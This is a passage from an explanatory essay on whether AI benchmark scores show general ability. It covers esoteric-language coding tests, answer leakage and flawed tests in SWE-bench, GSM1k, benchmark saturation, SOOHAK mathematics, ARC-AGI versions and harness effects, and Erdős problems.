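| Use tools, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Use tools and any method it likes | 79 |

The jump from 29 to 79 comes from a strategy that nobody had suggested to the agents. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming. In Python, they could name memory cells and reuse working code in later problems. To add two numbers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, but the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 did about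 as well when it had to use JavaScript or Rust.

The agents partly avoided the unfamiliar task by turning it into a familiar one, much like converting a base-9 sum to base 10. Compilers that produce Brainfuck already exist, so the idea probably wasn't new to the models. But the generated program works only if every part obeys Brainfuck's rules, so the agents had to understand those rules well enough to write a generator that follows them. People also commonly solve new problems by translating them into a form they can already handle. These results are good evidence of transfer, even though the problems were ordinary programming exercises.

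Hearing about the strategy was not enough for the weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both on its own and with written advice to use generators. It solved 64 when given a small library of working Python helpers, which contained no solutions to the problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 4 and reached only 7 even with the library. The obstacle for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was building the tools, while Haiku couldn't make use of them even when they were provided.

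The comparison between Kimi and GPT-5.4 is the most direct evidence here that models with nearly identical scores on a familiar task can differ greatly in their ability to adapt. In Python, Kimi solved 79 of the 80 problems and GPT-5.4 solved all 80. When they worked with tools in the four unfamiliar languages, Kimi solved 11.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 99.7%. The two ran in different software, but GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were similar when Sharma and colleagues ran it in the software they had used for Kimi.

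The zeros from the first study deserve as much caution as the perfect scores. They seemed to show that the models couldn't apply their programming skill to a new language, but GPT-5.4 could do so once it was able to run its programs. Altered tasks also become familiar after researchers publish them. Sharma and Chopra plan to add unpublished problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and to add more languages.

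### Would people do any better?

People are also slower in base 9, and most would make more mistakes, so a lower score on an altered task doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse under time pressure but can adapt when they have time to think and correct themselves. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage on a given occasion. They didn't test any people, so their suggestion about how people would do is a hypothesis.

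The hypothesis does suggest a useful test, which is to give a machine more time and see whether it improves. Sharma and colleagues did this by varying how many times the agents could run their programs. Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the number of allowed runs rose from three to unlimited. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku stayed near the bottom in both. By this test, Opus had a competence that the strict limit hid, while Haiku lacked either the competence or a way to use the extra runs.

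EsoLang-Bench has no human score to compare with these. The researcher who wrote solutions from the documentation showed that a person can do it, but was an expert who had helped design the test. The researcher could also run each program and correct it, while models given only one attempt could not. The agents worked in conditions much closer to the researcher's, and the best agents' results were also much closer to the researcher's.

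A fair comparison would require programmers who have never used Befunge-98 to work with the same documentation and tools as the models, within a set amount of time. Kimi's 6.3% in that language would be strong evidence against its having general intelligence if most of the programmers solved nearly all the problems, but much weaker evidence if most gave up after the first few. In the second case, GPT-5.4's 100% would also be more than a test of ordinary human ability requires.

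## Benchmarks whose answers leaked: SWE-bench and its successors

Most of the tasks so far were familiar to models because the training data described how to do them. For SWE-bench, the training data also contained many of the answers. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing models, that tests whether AI can repair software. Many programming benchmarks consist of code that anyone can download.

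### Real faults and hidden tests

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a framework for building websites. Each problem began as a GitHub issue, usually a bug report, that a programmer resolved by changing the code. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before that change, and must write its own change.

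A program then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass unless the repair broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original problems turned out to be unfair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies were soon routinely quoting their scores on it when they released new models.

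The projects' public histories contain both the issue and the programmer's change, which researchers call the gold patch. Release notes and online discussions also describe many of the changes. Developers train models on this kind of material to teach them programming, so a model can easily learn a test answer without anyone intending it.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit that found two faults, contamination and bad grading. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the information that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

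OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the problem's ID, its description, the tests and the gold patch. It had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details it hadn't been given, and it could even write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information came out, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some problems:

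- GPT-5.2 saw a fragment of a description, which mentioned avoiding a database query "when username is None". It named the right method and wrote the line that fixes it, `if username is None or password is None`.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted the four lines of code that the change removed and the comment above them, word for word.
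- Gemini 3 Flash saw only the ID of a problem about usernames that end in a line break. It produced the description and the complete fix, including the line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out a fault and its line numbers from an ID. GPT-5.2's hint revealed half the answer, but not the check on the password. The lines Opus quoted were in Astropy's code until the fix removed them, so Opus could have learned them from the code without seeing the fix.

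A model that remembers a fix can pass the problem even if it couldn't have repaired the fault itself, so a pass on that problem doesn't show ability. OpenAI's examples don't show how many of the 500 problems this affects.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how many problems had leaked by gradually revealing each problem's description. Experts checked whether a model's replies contained details it hadn't yet been shown. For each model, they found signs of leakage in more than 65% of problems, and recall of the patch or the tests in more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer because the 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled file paths from their training data up to 76% of the time,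 but also correctly named paths from elsewhere up to 53% of the time.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

The other fault OpenAI found is unrelated to memory. Its engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for one problem in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

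Tests like these lower scores, while contamination inflates them, partly by helping models pass these same tests. A model trained on the original change to Pylint, for example, can reproduce the required name. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible to solve fairly, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left for real improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

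SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. When OpenAI had questioned models about them, the models recalled fewer memorized details, and none reproduced a whole patch. But in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little to catch incomplete repairs. Some instructions were misleading or left out requirements.

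Even leaving out the tasks whose tests were too lax, nearly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks have flaws that tend to make correct solutions fail, by either count. Yet the best model failed fewer than a fifth of all the tasks. It must have met some requirements that the instructions didn't state, perhaps by following the conventions of the surrounding code, by luck or by remembering the original change.

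### Looking for leaks from outside

A developer can search its own training data for a test's questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words that appeared in both. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes this method and its main weakness, which is that it can miss reworded questions. Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the model's behavior.

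Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, looked for leaked tests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model's perplexity on a test is unusually low, the test may have been in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes another check, in which the model is given only the first 60% of a problem. If it still gives the right answer to a mathematics problem whose last figures are missing, it has probably memorized the problem.

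Asking the same question in several separate sessions also helps, as *Cross-Context Verification* proposes. Solutions should vary between sessions if the model reasons independently, so identical ones suggest that it remembers the answer. This works poorly for very small repairs, where a model that reasons well would also produce the same solution each time.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with the original programmers' changes and found no sign of word-for-word copying. But a model could have memorized which function to change and still written different code. According to the paper, Anthropic now screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and excludes the suspicious ones from its headline scores.

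Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects while preserving their logic, as in the altered tasks above. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered or rewrote code near the fault. In Django, for instance, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
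| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Every model kept at least about three quarters of its score. The new names caused most of the drop, and the models whose actions the researchers analyzed spent over 80% of their extra actions navigating the code. On one Django problem, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but made the same repair. An experienced Django programmer would also be slower if someone had renamed everything. So unfamiliar code explains part of the loss, without assuming that the models remembered the answers.

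Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise doesn't make the problems inherently harder, because GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 newer problems (17.27%) with or without it. But if the model had lost the same fraction of its score as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that could easily disappear by chance.

### A school test rewritten from scratch

A cleaner way to measure leakage is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test that Apple's team later turned into templates. They paid people to write new problems without help from AI, and kept 1,205 of them as GSM1k.

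The comparison would be misleading if the new problems were harder, so the researchers matched the two sets by number of steps and size of answers. They then showed people five problems, one of them new, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Given 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

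Some newer models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, particularly those in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The models with inflated scores could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, did 6% worse but solved more than half of them.

The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. The company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen some of the answers.

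Leakage didn't fully explain the drops either. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests partial memorization, but the correlation was weak. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the most inflated scores, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were trained on a few of the test's problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or tried several versions of a model and released the one that scored best. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that repeated scoring on the same test can leak information about it even if none of its questions enter the training data.

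### Hidden tests and newly written mathematics

If leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores, tests with secret questions should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks to see which had become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together to tell apart. They measured this with the index

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

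where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (an index of at least 0.7). Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private benchmarks did not differ significantly from public ones, which seems to count against leaked answers as the main cause of saturation, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

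The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. For a test with 400 questions and top scores of 90% and 86%, this gives an index of 0.86, while counting all 400 questions gives 0.05. When the researchers recalculated the index using every question, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but more than four in five moved to another of the five categories.

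SOOHAK, a collection of new mathematics problems, gives better evidence of how models handle unseen questions. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had professors, doctoral students and other contributors write the problems without AI. At most two reviewers could read a submission before its author agreed to include it, and the team plans to keep the problems secret until late 2026. The collection has three parts: 702 problems from school olympiad to early graduate level (SOOHAK-Mini), 340 at graduate or research level (Challenge), and 99 that have no valid answer because they are badly posed (Refusal). The table gives average scores over three tries.

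| Model | SOOHAK-Mini | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 66.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 10.4% |

Son and colleagues conclude that open models, which anyone can download and run, transfer less reliably than closed ones to unpublished, research-related mathematics. But part of the gap comes from how the team selected problems. It admitted a problem to Challenge only if several large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, had failed to solve it, with no such requirement for closed models. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, also did worse than Kimi, an open one. With more time to reason, GPT-OSS-120B went from solving 18.5% of the Challenge problems at least once in three tries to solving 29.7%.

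SOOHAK-Mini's problems were unpublished too, and the best open model came within about six percentage points of GPT-5 on them. So new wording alone doesn't cause the gap, which appears only on the hardest problems. Memorization also can't easily explain the SOOHAK-Mini scores, since the answers weren't available. In the Qwen3 family, success on Challenge rose from 2.9% for the smallest model tested to 15.3% for one about 50 times larger. Together with GSM1k, these results suggest that most of the gain in mathematics doesn't come from leaked answers. Developers may still have trained their models on large numbers of similar problems.

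### Rankings and absolute scores

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians would have locked the test questions away, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but AI researchers put them online and competed over them for decades. Hardt argues that the field made progress anyway because a benchmark can rank models correctly even if it overstates how good they are.

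The best-known example, which also inspired GSM1k, is a 2019 study of ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test from photographs they collected by the original method. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but models that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one.

Stanford AIMS Lab compares these two uses of a benchmark to a compass and a certificate. A researcher who wants to know which of two training methods works better needs only the compass, meaning a correct ranking. Inflated scores can still rank the methods correctly, but they undermine a claim that a model has reached human level, which requires the certificate.

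Leakage can also distort rankings, because it doesn't benefit every model equally. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 on the original SWE-bench Verified projects but slightly behind on the disguised ones. DeepSeek kept its large lead. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy when the gap between two models is much larger than the likely effect of leakage.

### Learned the answers or practiced the type?

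A company could write thousands of new school problems in the style of GSM8K and train a model on them. No answers would leak, and the model would probably do well on GSM1k. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test data. They don't consider it cheating, but warn that it can make a model look more capable than one that has simply had less practice.

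To correct for differences in preparation, researchers gave all the models the same extra training on the relevant type of task before comparing them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the extra training, both followed the same trend, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU had apparently come from better preparation for it.

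SOOHAK suggests that practice matters for people as well. Teams of students with olympiad experience outperformed a team of researchers with doctorates. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the contest-like format, and don't conclude that the students were better mathematicians.

Several checks can help distinguish a model that has memorized a test's answers from one that has practiced its type of problem, or from one with a wider ability:

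| Check | Memorized answers | Practice on the type | Wider ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same type and difficulty | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Problems with essential information removed | Model may still give the answer | Model can't give the answer | Model can't give the answer |
| Same practice for every model first | Lead remains on the leaked problems | Lead shrinks or disappears | Lead remains |
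| A different type of problem that needs similar reasoning | Score falls | Score falls | Much of the score holds |

The leading models of 2024 passed the first check for school mathematics, but the evidence for software repair is weaker. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and only 17.27% of the newer problems. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so leaked answers may explain much of that gap or very little. Engineers could settle this by writing new problems for private projects and matching them to the old ones as carefully as Zhang and colleagues did. Even a model that passed that check might only have practiced repairing software, so a test of wider ability needs a type of problem that its developers didn't prepare it for.

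## Puzzles designed to be new: ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that he hoped neither a machine nor its developers could prepare for. The test, now called ARC-AGI, is in its third version. When that version came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September the best score under the same conditions was 62.7%.

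### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a known task can't show intelligence, because developers can give a program skill without making it intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply more training data. With enough data, even a look-up table could master a video game by treating each new situation like the most similar stored one, yet be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

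Like Maudlin, Chollet treats a good performance as stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, while a chess program may owe its skill to its engineers' intelligence. He compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof. He concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

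He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formula scores the system on each task within some range, such as the tasks that people can learn, and averages the results. Leaving aside the weights for how valuable each task is, a task that the system learns to a required standard adds

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities rest on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a job:

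- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. It is zero if the shortest program that handles the examples also handles every new case.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it began to practice.
- Experience is the share that it received during practice.

A system that reaches the standard with half as much prior knowledge and experience scores twice as high on that task.

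Computing pi adds nothing to a system's score on Chollet's measure of intelligence. Suppose the task is to give the digit at any position, with several thousand positions as examples. The shortest program that gets all the examples right is one that computes pi, and it gets every other position right too, so the generalization difficulty is zero. Similarly, Chollet says that a sorting program that has been proven correct doesn't generalize to new lists, because there is no uncertainty about them. With only four digits as examples, the difficulty would be high, but a language model trained on text about pi already has the solution, so its priors are large.

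The formula can give credit for a learned procedure. A system that worked out long multiplication from three examples would score much higher than one that needed millions. The score depends on how many examples a model needed to learn to multiply, which a test of multiplication doesn't measure.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet offers the formula as one useful definition of intelligence among several, and one of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, treats it that way. The speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

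### A sample puzzle

Chollet wanted puzzles that require almost no acquired knowledge, so that people and machines could be compared fairly. The puzzles require only what psychologists think people are born with: a sense of objects, of agents with goals, of small numbers, and of simple geometry. They use no language or learned symbols such as arrows.

The following puzzle is a made-up example and is easier than most real ones. Each digit stands for a color, and 0 is an empty cell. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to the last grid.

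```
            Input          Output

Example 1   2 0 0 3 3      0 0 0 3 3
            2 0 0 3 3      0 0 0 3 3
            2 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0

Example 2   0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
            1 1 1 0 0      1 1 1 0 0
            0 0 0 0 3      0 0 0 0 0

Example 3   4 0 4 0 6      0 0 0 0 6
            0 0 0 0 6      0 0 0 0 6
            4 0 4 0 6      0 0 0 0 6

Test        7 7 0 0 5      ?
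            7 0 0 5 5
            0 0 0 5 5
```

In the first example, the rule could be to keep color 3, the shape on the right, the square, or whatever is biggest. In the second example, color 3 disappears and a line on the left stays, which leaves only size. But size could mean the color with the most cells or the largest connected shape. In the third example, color 6 stays even though it fills only three cells and color 4 fills four, so the rule is to keep the largest connected shape. In the test grid, the shape in color 5 has five cells and the one in color 7 has three, so the 7s disappear.

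A program that applies this rule would take a few minutes to write. The difficulty is all in finding the rule, whereas in long addition or the Tower of Hanoi the rule is well known and the difficulty is in following it without making a mistake.

### Three versions

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles like this one, on larger grids. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University, people solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average. Machines did worse for years. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, held a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. It raised the best machine result from 33% to 55.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Shortly afterward a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) cites this rapid progress as a reason for making a harder version.

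ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact. For each puzzle, some of the people who tried it solved it without special training. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24.03%, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq's system, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, got 54% at $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

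ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then carry out a plan over several levels. At the launch, people had solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

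with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets only 1% for that level. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

At launch, the human figure in the formula came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, instead describes the median of the players who completed the level, which is an easier standard and leaves out everyone who gave up. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 14, a model that took 14 would score 51% by the first standard and 100% by the second. Such a change couldn't explain much of the rise, though, because the median player would have to take about eleven times as many actions as the second-best to turn 0.5% into 62.7%.

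### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer built.

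| Model tested (2026) | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

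The first figure is from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. The original version listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first, with 0.37%. The October and November Standard scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7% appears in ARC Prize's general list with no harness specified, but it is so far above the model's Standard score that it must come from the Provider Adapter.

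OpenAI was the first to complain about the official harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that a model that could solve open mathematical problems did so badly at simple games. The harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action. Chollet largely accepted the complaint, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but allows general settings that any customer can use.

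A test with Duke University shows the reason for that line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had tailored to it, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflected the knowledge of whoever wrote the harness. A feature that only preserves the model's own reasoning adds no such knowledge.

For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% result also cost less than the 62.7% result, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Forgetting probably caused much of Astra's loss in the Standard harness. People playing the games remember what they have just tried, so in that respect the Provider Adapter harness compares Astra with them more fairly. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with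 only its notes, and it needs a common setup to compare companies.

Comparisons over time must use scores from the same column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months is still very large.

### How a new format becomes familiar

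Chollet distinguishes handling new examples of a known kind of problem, which he calls local generalization, from handling kinds of problem that neither the system nor its developers foresaw. He designed the ARC puzzles to test the second ability, but once a format is public, developers can prepare for it. A free program called RE-ARC generates unlimited new examples of the original training puzzles, and the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

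ARC Prize (2025) also found signs that commercial models had learned the format. The prompts showed the grids as numbers and didn't mention colors, but a model's reasoning referred to the right color for each number. It must have learned the color code from ARC material. The code doesn't reveal the answers, and the puzzles used for official scores aren't public, so a model still has to find a rule for each one, but it no longer has to work out what kind of rule to look for.

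The timing of gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that training on similar puzzles may have helped. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both still below 1% in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Opus 5, developed after the format became public, scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. But on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and only tied with two other models, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on.

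Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and a long memory, so the gap doesn't prove that the earlier scores came from practice. But it shows that a model can be excellent at inferring rules from grids and still do very badly at a simple game. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is now weak evidence of the general ability that Chollet had in mind.

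Dismissing the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the same way would be a mistake. The official games are hidden, and an entrant in ARC Prize's competition told the organizers that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. Astra's notes also show that it recorded each object's position and each control's effect in a compact code it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of planned changes. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added more programs as it met guards and moving patrols. Practice on similar games may have taught it to work like this, but it wrote down the rules of the particular game it was playing. That is considerably better evidence of transfer than anything a model can do with pi.

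### Efficient at what?

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but by its own measure of learning efficiency, the gap has closed.

However, that measure covers only what happens after the game begins. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge that helps with the task, which for Astra includes whatever it learned from a vast body of text and possibly from many similar games. People have prior knowledge too, from evolution and from a childhood that may have included video games. Nobody has found a way to measure Astra's prior knowledge and a person's on the same scale, so Astra's efficiency within a game doesn't establish how intelligent it is by Chollet's definition.

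Some researchers do limit the training data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles. Another system, CompressARC, solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 without any earlier training. Both systems come closer to what the formula rewards, but they can only solve grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this worry about Chollet's approach in general, warning that his benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's definition requires a broad range of tasks, but no version of ARC has covered one.

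### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. Other tests support its caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that on real work tasks from Epoch AI, neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

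ARC has now had three versions, and each new one replaced a version that machines were mastering. To critics, this is a familiar pattern. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained decades ago that whenever a computer managed something new, people would say it wasn't thinking. Chollet had answered McCorduck in 2019, before the first version of ARC was replaced. In his view, the critics of chess programs never changed their standard; they saw that the intelligence lay in building the program. ARC Prize adds that the series exists to find what people can still do and machines can't, so it has to change as machines improve.

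The reply answers the charge that a full score on ARC-AGI-3 should have settled the matter, but it doesn't justify treating the score as unimportant. *ARC Prize 2024* called the failure of every entrant to win the grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". As with the botched sum, success must then be some evidence for general intelligence, except to the extent that practice on the format explains the success. ARC Prize's statements about Astra are consistent with that, but a sceptic who cited the 0.5% score in March and dismisses the scores since then is moving the goalposts.

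The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may change the standard in a more basic way. It is planned for early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will test for the invention of new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so failing one counted against a machine. If most people would fail ARC-AGI-4 too, it would be closer to a test of superintelligence than of general intelligence.

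## Open mathematical problems

A system that solves a problem nobody has solved before can't be reciting the answer. In that respect, open problems are a stronger test than the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI, whose designers know the solutions and could leak them. But the method may still be familiar, since many problems are open because nobody has had time to work on them, and some of these can be solved with a standard technique. Computer searches have also found new formulas for pi, but the programs that ran them could do little else.

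Much of the debate over AI's recent mathematics is therefore about the difference between reaching a new result with known methods and creating a new concept that other mathematicians use.

### Problems that only looked open

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them and records which are still open.

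GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom had listed as open because he didn't know of the papers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

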